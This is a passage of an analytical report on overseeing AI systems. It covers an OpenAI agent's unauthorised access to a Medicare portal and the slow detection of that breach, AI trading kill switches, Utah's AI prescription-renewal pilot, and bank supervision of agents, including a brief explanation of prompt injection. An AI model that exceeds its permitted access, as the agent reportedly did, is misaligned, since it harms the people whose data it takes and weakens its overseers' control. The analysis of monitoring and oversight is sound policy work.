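At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough". He explained that OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts before telling anyone, but now thought it better to give a warning with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the e-mail. This is probably his most important admission for supervision, because it means the government depended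 on the company to report itself.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish its findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post based on official documents and press reports, the main proposals are for the government to consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents within a set time, and to explore legal protection for those that disclose them. The government would also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

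HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the federal police had not opened an investigation into the incident, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### How long each stage took

Three intervals make the two cases easier to compare. "Act to harm" is the time from a system's wrong action to the damage. "Act to detection" is the time from that action until someone who could respond notices a problem. "Detection to stop" is the time from then until the same thing can't keep happening.

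| Interval | Knight Capital | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Act to harm | Almost none, since each trade changed Knight's position immediately | Almost none, since the agent had the information once it opened the files |
| Act to detection | Probably minutes at most, since staff saw positions building up at the opening | Up to 54 days for OpenAI and 84 days for Services Australia |
| Detection to stop | Most of the 45 minutes | 34 days from OpenAI's record to the portal's closure, or about 4 days from when the agency read the e-mail |

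The figures for Knight start with the first wrong trade. If they started with the faulty installation, up to five days would separate the act from the harm, and a second technician could have found the mistake in that time. For the portal, "stop" means closing the vulnerability. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access, so taking the portal offline prevented a repeat but did not cut off any ongoing access.

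For a system that does damage at a steady rate, the total is roughly

damage = r × (d + s)

where r is the damage per minute, d is the time to detection and s is the time from detection to stop. At Knight, r was about $10 million a minute and d was close to zero, so nearly all the loss came from s. Better detection at the opening would have saved little, whereas stopping the router within a minute would have saved almost everything.

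If the same router had run a thousand times more slowly, it would have made about 4,000 trades in the first 45 minutes and taken over five months of trading to build up the same positions. The technicians would have had plenty of time to find the fault.

Slowing the agent down by the same factor would have made no difference, because nobody was watching. If it had originally spent an hour on the portal, it would have needed about six weeks, and would still have finished before OpenAI recorded anything in August. The formula also fits this case badly, since the known harm happened at the start and did not grow with each day of delay, although the risk that another agent or a criminal would find the same vulnerability did.

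Speed still matters in the Medicare case, partly because agents that work quickly produce far more records than people can read, just as they produced more code than reviewers could check. Information Age reports that by October, OpenAI was using AI models to search around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Attackers may also be getting faster. According to HeadTopics, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, the four days that Services Australia needed to close the portal would give a determined attacker far too much time.

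### What a limit on the agent would have to say

A few lines of arithmetic could have contained the accident at Knight, but an equivalent rule is harder to write for an agent that does research on the web.

If OpenAI had given the agent a list of permitted websites, the list might well have included the portal, which is a proper source for questions about medical spending. A cap on the number of pages the agent can open would not help much either, because opening a single non-public file is already a breach, while legitimate research may need thousands of public pages.

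OpenAI presumably wanted the agent to open only files that the public may see. To enforce that rule, OpenAI's software would need information about which files the Australian government meant to publish. The portal's owner had that information, but its controls did not keep the agent out. A broker's software has an order's price and size before it sends the order, whereas permission to read a file depends on someone else's intentions.

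Cutting the agent off from the internet entirely would have worked whatever it tried. Like the memory cap in the Bun port, this limit does not rely on the model to follow an instruction. But an agent without internet access can't do live research, so the developer would learn less about how it behaves in real use. Saved copies of web pages could make up for some of this loss.

OpenAI has kept internet access for at least some training and put more effort into detection. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it is not meant to. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that he told the inquiry staff can then stop the training.

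In a later case, OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, whereas it had taken 83 days to e-mail Medicare's operator. This suggests that much of the earlier delay came from how OpenAI monitored its agents and handled incidents, which a company can change without changing the model. Knight's problem was also partly in how it handled warnings, because its 97 warnings went to people who didn't read such messages. OpenAI's warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

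Still, we can't tell from one timely report how many incidents the alarm misses. The alarm also needs a working definition of improper use, and an agent with many possible actions may do something the definition doesn't cover.

Mandatory reporting could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its e-mail. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. The parliamentary inquiry also recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. These experts might shorten the earlier delay if they could see the agents' records and had tools to search them.

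### Breeden's question about AI trading

Breeden returned to the speed of AI in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's Sintra Forum on 30 June 2026. She said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly. If many agents reacted the same way to an event, they could deepen a market fall. She asked "whether guardrails are needed, analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

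Breeden listed kill switches among several things that simulations could investigate, but she proposed no rule. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* makes the idea sound more advanced than it was. The Bank is working on these simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents' design lead to herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden had already told British lawmakers about the Bank's herding tests, in a letter disputing their charge of a "wait-and-see" approach.

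The case for a market-wide guardrail is that limits at individual firms cannot catch many firms selling at once. Suppose 50 firms each have a limit of $100 million, and each firm's agents sell $90 million of shares in the same minute. The market must absorb $4.5 billion of sales, yet no firm has broken its limit. Having a person approve each order would be too slow, and Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. A circuit breaker also responds only to prices, so it works even if no one understands the agents.

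But for that reason, existing breakers already cover AI trading, and it is not obvious what a new one would add. If it stopped only AI agents, firms would have to label orders that came from AI agents, including those that an agent suggested and a person approved. Someone would also have to establish within seconds that faulty models had caused a fall in prices, when a fall caused by bad news might look the same. And if some of the agents were buying, switching them all off could make prices fall faster.

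Halts also stop people who need to sell from selling, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. It closed the stock market early on 4 and 7 January, and the authorities then suspended it. The design may have been partly to blame, since the breaker paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall, only two percentage points further.

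A kill switch at each firm seems easier to justify. The firm knows which of its programs are agents and can disconnect them when their positions exceed a limit, a control Knight lacked. Whether the market needs more than that depends on how strongly agents herd, so it makes sense to run the simulations before writing a rule.

Limits on orders would not catch harm that occurs before an agent trades. An agent researching a company could open non-public files, as OpenAI's agent did, and then use what it read to buy a modest number of shares at an ordinary price.

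## Utah's prescription renewals: human review withdrawn in stages

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Patients who take a drug for a chronic condition can pay $4, answer the chatbot's questions and have a renewal sent to a pharmacy.

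Deciding whether a drug still suits a patient takes judgement, unlike limiting trading orders, which needs only a price and a size. Utah therefore relies on doctors to check the system. At first they review each renewal before it goes out, then each one afterwards, and finally only a small sample.

### What Utah allowed

Utah law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, exempts Doctronic for 12 months from enforcement of some state laws, including rules on unlicensed practice and parts of the telehealth law. The state also won't discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to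 sue still apply.

Doctronic can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but can't change the dose or start a new drug. The original list had about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them, and injections. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

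| Step | What the system does | When it stops or refers the patient to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verifies who the patient is | It cannot identify the patient |
| Prescription | Reads a photo of the label or bottle | The name does not match or the details are unclear |
| Pharmacy records | Looks up recent prescriptions in Surescripts, a national database | A newer prescription has a different dose or schedule |
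| Medical questions | Asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, new illnesses and laboratory tests | The answers conflict, the case is complex, or the drug may be causing problems |
| Decision | Applies clinical guidelines | The case falls outside them |

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one of Doctronic's doctors. Patients also have to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

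The system mainly either renews a prescription or refers the patient, which makes it easier to test than an open-ended chatbot. But it relies heavily on what patients say, and a patient may not know that their kidneys have got worse. Its decisions are also harder to check than sepsis predictions. Hospital records showed within weeks whether a patient had developed sepsis, but a bad renewal may do harm months later, or the harm may look like a symptom of the disease being treated. Utah therefore mainly measures how often doctors agree with the system.

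### From 250 patients to 250 prescriptions per group

The signed agreement has three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before a prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts differ on whether phase one covers 250 cases in total or 250 for each group of drugs. The agreement set a total of 250 patients, but the state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group now moves to phase two separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

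This is a considerable improvement. Under the old rule, 250 patients who mostly wanted blood pressure pills could also have ended advance review for blood thinners. The original list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If those classes are the groups, phase one will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions, and the least-used groups will stay under full review the longest.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one in August 2026. It describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase. Doctronic's page for patients, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, says a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal", which is true only of the later phases. The first 12-month term ran until October, and any extension needed a separate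 state decision.

### The first five months

In May, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and considered 69% of the referrals appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, these rates work out as follows.

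| Doctronic's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Refer to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the referral overly cautious) |

The doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, which Fierce Healthcare describes only as a small sample. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, compared with about two for 1,000 recommendations.

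Doctronic's decisions matched the doctor's in about 85% of all cases (848 of 1,000). But doctors favoured renewal so often that a program that approved every request would have matched them 74% of the time, if we count the overly cautious referrals as cases the doctor would have renewed. Doctronic improves on that by picking out the cases that need a doctor.

When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But this procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because the second doctor did not review renewals that the first had approved. If a second doctor had also reviewed those and questioned 5% of them, at least one doctor would have questioned nearly 14% of the recommendations.

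The state's data sheet calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says the office is in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Fewer needless referrals would help patients, but after such a change, the first five months of results would no longer describe the system in use.

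### Whether the reviewing doctor is a real check

High agreement can mean that the system is good or that doctors defer to it. Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of its recommendations, but they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might have missed it too.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. That is encouraging if the reviewers decide independently. If they all see the AI's recommendation first, it could push them towards the same answer and raise both rates of agreement.

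A randomised trial in Pakistan shows how much bad AI advice can affect doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) divided 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, into two equal groups. Both groups worked through six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. One group received advice without deliberate errors, while the other received advice with errors planted in three cases.

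The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). If the planted errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

The trial was small, and diagnosing a written case is different from deciding whether someone should stay on the same pill. It also had no comparison group working without AI, so we can't know from it whether the doctors would have done better alone. But it shows that training and a medical licence are not enough for someone to reliably catch a model's mistakes.

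The model can also check the clinician. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried this with OpenAI. Its tool reviewed clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious a problem it found. The clinician still made the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In a sample of records graded by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

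OpenAI helped run the study, which found no statistically significant difference in patient outcomes. The study is still relevant to Utah because Penda's clinicians formed their own judgement before the model commented. If the model missed a problem, the patient still had the clinician's original decision. In Utah the AI goes first, and a doctor who defers to it adds little. A bad warning could still mislead a clinician at Penda, so having the clinician decide first doesn't eliminate automation bias.

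Utah could test its reviewers at little expense by planting known errors, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, among the cases they review. The same test would show whether people who approve a coding agent's actions really check them. Doctors could also record their own decision on some cases before seeing the AI's. Without such tests, nobody can tell how much protection patients lose when advance review ends.

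### What a clean record can show

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analyzed cases where doctors and the system disagreed, and rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

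A short record without serious incidents can't rule out rare ones. If each case has a probability p of serious harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Cases with no serious harm | 95% upper bound | Harmed patients per 100,000 at that rate |
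|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below these bounds. But even after a perfect record through the original first two phases, no one could tell whether the system was very safe or seriously harmed one patient in 500.

Even that is generous, because the 1,250 cases include those from phase one, when a doctor can stop a bad renewal. Those cases test the AI and the doctor together. Suppose 4% of the AI's renewals are unsafe and doctors catch three-quarters of them. Patients then receive unsafe renewals 1% of the time in phase one and 4% in phase two. Only phase two tests the AI without the doctor, and finding no unsafe renewals among its 1,000 patients would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the unsafe rate.

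A total also gives little information about individual drugs. If only five of the first 250 patients took a blood thinner and none came to harm, the exact upper bound on the rate of harm for that drug would be 45%. Counting cases by drug group helps, though a group can still include common and rarely used drugs.

The formula also assumes that someone notices every serious harm. Under the agreement, Doctronic has to report adverse outcomes "of which [it] becomes aware". A patient who has a stomach bleed after a renewal may go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of the pilot.

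The best comparison for Doctronic is with patients who renew through a doctor's office, because it would be unfair to hold it to a standard that ordinary renewals don't meet. If serious harm affected 0.1% of patients in ordinary care and 0.2% with the AI, a study would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The pilot is therefore more useful for finding common mistakes, such as missed drug interactions, than for measuring how often rare harm occurs.

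In phase three, a doctor would review only 5–10% of renewals, so each dangerous renewal would have a 90–95% chance of going unreviewed. If there were ten dangerous renewals in a month, a 10% sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time, and a 5% sample about 60%. Sampling can reveal a widespread fault, but by then the patients in the sample may already have taken the drug.

### The medical board's objections

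The board that licenses Utah's doctors learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board wrote that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a doctor may need to change the dose or look for side effects. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

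The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI had to make the same checks as a doctor, and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They also pointed out that the board's role was advisory, and invited the board to review the data.

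The reply gives a good reason not to stop phase one, but it is a weaker answer to the board's main concern, which applies most to the phases without advance review. The state says the system must first prove safe, but the original agreement lists the rate at which the AI and doctors agree as a benchmark and sets no minimum for it.

The board's chair, Alan Smith, told AP in July, "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now." He said he often finds that patients' circumstances have changed after six months. Blood thinners, for example, can become dangerous if someone develops a stomach ulcer.

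The state took this problem more seriously in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). Surescripts lists the drugs a patient has received, but not recent blood tests, blood pressure or a new diagnosis the patient forgot to mention. The memo argues that ordinary renewals often lack this information too. Utah's pharmacists can already provide an emergency refill of some drugs without a doctor's approval, and doctors covering for colleagues may approve a queue of requests after only a brief look.

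The office acknowledges in the memo that its comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and past records matter most in long-term treatment. But requiring full health records would exclude many people the pilot is supposed to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline.

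That compromise rests partly on the claim that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, which says kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the original list. The memo also proposes that patients on some blood thinners have current laboratory results on file, answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and see a doctor after about 90 days. These rules address Smith's example directly, and I think they are a better response to the board than the comparison with busy doctors.

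Refusing or delaying renewals can also harm patients. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medication as prescribed. But many of these cases have causes other than a missing renewal, and the state said in an early update that it did not yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits.

### Liability and scope creep

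Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised further problems in *JAMA Health Forum* in March: there was little evidence of how the system performed before launch, the state had no plans for an independent evaluation, and Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises the article.

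The evidence was thin. Doctronic's one published study, by its own scientists, compared the AI's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of doctors in 500 telehealth visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Doctronic cites the 99.2% figure on its page for patients, but neither figure measures whether the AI can tell when someone should stop taking a drug. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

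The state has acted on some of these criticisms. It began an independent evaluation, and its slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. The May memo also objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and exempting the pilot's renewals from the cap. Its FAQ now says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must have insurance or cover the risk themselves.

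A licensed doctor's name also appears on every renewal, which the state presents as a guarantee that someone is accountable. The name gives an injured patient someone to sue, but from phase two it doesn't show that a doctor checked the prescription, because the named doctor may not have seen the renewal before it went out. The state has also agreed not to discipline doctors just for letting their names be used this way.

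Mello also warned of "scope creep". Once people have accepted a system, its supplier may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes. The state must approve changes to the drug list, so this kind of expansion would at least be visible.

Changes to the software are harder to see. The agreement provides for regular updates and mentions feeding clinical outcomes back into training, although Doctronic says it never uses patients' information to train AI models. The agreement does not specify which updates would return the system to phase one, as an FDA-style change plan could. A new version might therefore receive lighter supervision because of an older version's performance.

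### The federal question

US states regulate medical practice, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice, but some experts told AP that it may fall under the FDA's authority because it directly affects medical decisions.

Doctronic's executives would not tell AP whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency said it had not authorised any AI chatbots, but it has signalled a hands-off approach. Utah says its agreement waives only state rules and leaves the FDA's powers intact. That is correct, but it does not settle whether Doctronic needs federal approval. Unless the FDA takes up the question, the state is the only regulator examining the system before patients use it.

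### Stricter terms for later pilots

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more healthcare pilots. One, from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can write a patient's first prescription, though only for acne creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two doctors must review every prescription in the pilot's first phase. To move past that phase, the system must reach at least 95% agreement with the reviewing doctors and miss no "hard stops", cases in which it must refuse or hand over to a doctor.

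These terms are clearer than Doctronic's original ones, but whether a system meets the 95% threshold still depends on how the state counts disagreement. Doctronic would have failed with the 91% from its first reviewers and passed with the 97% it reached after a second opinion.

The numbers are also smaller. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that advance review covers the first 100 patients, followed by weekly review for the next 400 and then monthly checks of at least 10%. The AI can miss a hard stop only in a patient who should trigger one, and perhaps only ten of the first 100 would. If it missed none in those ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. Even if all 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop, the rate could be as high as 3%.

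This risk may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling. Nolla also met the medical board before its pilot was approved, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

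## US bank supervisors: guidance for older models and a framework for agents

Utah worked out how to check Doctronic's AI largely as it went along. US bank supervisors already had a general method for checking models. They published it in 2011, and banks have applied it to credit scores, fraud detection and forecasts of loan losses. The supervisors revised the method in April 2026 but left out agents and generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In November, one of the supervisors issued a separate framework for these systems.

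### Three documents and their legal weight

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share federal supervision of state-chartered banks. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC and the Federal Reserve developed the 2011 guidance together, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number.

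| Document | Issued by | Covers | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7, April 2011 | OCC and Federal Reserve, later the FDIC | Models that produce quantitative estimates | Guidance, but examiners could criticise a bank that fell short |
| SR 26-2, 17 April 2026 | All three agencies | The same, without generative AI and agents | Guidance, with no criticism for non-compliance alone |
| Bulletin 2026-54, 4 November 2026 | OCC alone | Mainly generative AI and agents | A resource for examiners that sets no expectations for banks |

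A bank that ignored SR 11-7 broke no statute, but its examiners could press it to change. The agencies gave up much of that power in April, when they promised in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way.

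The OCC expects even less of banks under the November framework. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

### How a bank tests a credit score

The April revision kept the main parts of the 2011 method but dropped the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year. The timing of reviews now depends on the model.

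The method starts with a stated purpose, such as estimating the chance that a credit card applicant will fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. This purpose specifies the people, the event and the period, so anyone can later check whether the estimate was right. If the bank wants to use the model for small businesses instead, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies recommend further analysis, because even a sound model is risky when misapplied.

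Next, reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions to assess whether it is conceptually sound. If the score is a logistic regression, as Epic's first sepsis model was, they can check each coefficient. A coefficient that lowered the estimated risk for people with more missed payments would need an explanation.

Outcomes analysis compares the estimates with what happened. Suppose the score gave 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of falling behind. About 200 of them should do so, and if borrowers fall behind independently, the standard deviation is

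√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

If 260 fall behind, the result is more than four standard deviations above what was expected, which is very unlikely to be chance. A recession could still be the cause, since borrowers who lose their jobs in the same month do not fall behind independently, so the bank would have to investigate before blaming the score. Even for a credit score, the evidence takes two years to arrive and is incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have paid.

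Monitoring gives an earlier warning. Lenders often use the population stability index, which compares the mix of scores today with the mix when they built the model:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the original share of applicants in score band i and aᵢ is the current share. If the low, middle and high bands held 20%, 50% and 30% of applicants and now hold 30%, 50% and 20%, the index is 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a minor change and anything above 0.25 needs attention. The index shows only that the applicants have changed, and the score may still rank them well.

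Finally, the agencies want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in approving it and have enough standing to get it changed. For a credit-scoring model, a second team might do this by building a rival model from the same data.

### The same tests on an agent that handles disputes

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle disputed card payments. The agent runs on a model from an outside developer. It reads the customer's complaint and any receipts, looks up the payment, and asks the shop for evidence. It then either refunds up to $200 or refuses and explains why.

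Stating a purpose still works for agents, but it takes more effort. A credit-scoring model can only produce a number, so its purpose describes nearly everything it does. An agent told to "resolve card disputes" could promise to waive a fee or close an account while doing so, so the bank has to list the actions the agent may take and remove its access to the rest.

The conceptual soundness test doesn't work for the model inside the agent. The developer probably won't show the bank the model's training data, and the model's billions of weights have no individual meanings for a reviewer to check. The agent's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer, as happened with DeepSeek-R1 in the experiments with hints. Reviewers can still examine the system around the model, including the bank policies in its context and the limits on its tools.

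Opaque models were a problem before agents, and SR 26-2 addresses them. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, reviewers can compare its results with those of other models. For products from outside suppliers, SR 26-2 recommends outcomes analysis and continued monitoring. These checks therefore matter more for the dispute agent than for the credit score, but they are also weaker when applied to the agent.

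Outcomes analysis is weaker because the bank never learns of many of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent refuses 3,000 refunds in a month, 300 of them wrongly. If only one in five of the wronged customers complains again, the bank sees 60 mistakes and calculates an error rate of 2%, when the true rate is 10%. For a better estimate, experienced staff would have to review a random sample of the refused cases and decide each one afresh, ideally without seeing the agent's answer. With 400 cases and a measured error rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

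That sample could show whether the decisions were right, if the staff agree on what the bank's policy requires. The agent's letters are harder to assess. A program can check a stated fee against the price list, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an explanation was fair or whether it discouraged someone from appealing.

Monitoring still catches a sudden change in the number of refunds, tool calls or cases passed to staff, but it is harder to find out why the number changed. The developer may have updated the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or an employee may have edited the instructions. Fraudsters may have learned which story gets a refund. They could also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in a document it will read, such as a receipt. Prompt injection doesn't work on a credit-scoring model because the model doesn't follow written instructions,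 although applicants can still lie about their income.

Independent challenge carries over to agents best, provided the challengers change their methods. They would try to trick the agent and look for cases it handles badly, rather than rebuild the model. A second language model could help because it can read every case, and banks may be tempted to leave much of the work to it. But it may share the first model's blind spots, much as Sumner's reviewing agents probably did.

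### What the agencies left out in April

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It says banks should use their existing risk management and governance practices to determine suitable controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Consumer protection law, fair lending law and anti-money-laundering rules still apply. Banks therefore still need controls when they run an agent, but the footnote doesn't specify which of the older tests they should use.

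Other AI models, such as a neural network that scores card payments for fraud, remain within the guidance. The guidance can therefore cover only part of a product. If the dispute agent consults that fraud score before it pays a refund, the guidance covers the score but not how the agent uses it. A contributor to the community blog of FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, argues that banks must now define for themselves where "the model" ends, in supplier contracts and board reports as well as validation documents.

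The agencies also excluded deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Knight Capital's order router would probably have been excluded for this reason, despite the damage it did. The guidance was meant to address bad estimates that lead to bad decisions, rather than every risk from software that handles a bank's money.

### Sixteen components under six pillars

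The OCC describes its framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), as mainly relevant to generative AI and agents. The title refers to what US law had called artificial intelligence, not to machines that outperform people at everything. An executive order from the autumn of 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for it. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a bad loan is still a credit risk if an agent approved it.

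The framework has 16 components, on subjects such as privacy, testing and suppliers, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Applied to the dispute agent, they raise questions like these:

| Pillar | Question about the dispute agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which disputes may it settle, and may it pay refunds itself? |
| Risk | What happens to a customer whom it wrongly refuses? |
| Control | What prevents a refund above its limit? |
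| Oversight | Who watches it, and who is accountable for its mistakes? |
| Resilience | Can staff take over the disputes if the bank switches it off? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

The OCC's treatment of purpose is the clearest advance on the older guidance. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that a bank may define an agent's boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". Anything the agent does outside those boundaries may count as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. If the dispute agent waives a late fee for a customer who deserved it, the bank would still have to find out why the agent was able to. This rule is sensible because the same gap in controls could let the agent waive fees for customers who did not deserve it,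 and an examiner can apply the rule without deciding whether a customer deserved the waiver.

### Why a simple agent can be riskier than a sophisticated model

The OCC wants controls to depend on the consequences of a failure and on how much the system does by itself. It says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

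A hypothetical example shows why. The simple agent makes 100,000 payments a day, gets one in 10,000 wrong, and loses $500 on each error, or $5,000 a day. The sophisticated model writes 1,000 drafts a day, and one in 20 contains an error. Staff catch 45 of those 50 errors, and the other five cost $20 each to fix, or $100 a day. The sophisticated model's error rate is 500 times as high as the simple agent's, but its daily losses are one-fiftieth as large.

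Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the framework's four tiers of risk, which the OCC offers as illustrations.

| Tier | Typical features | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
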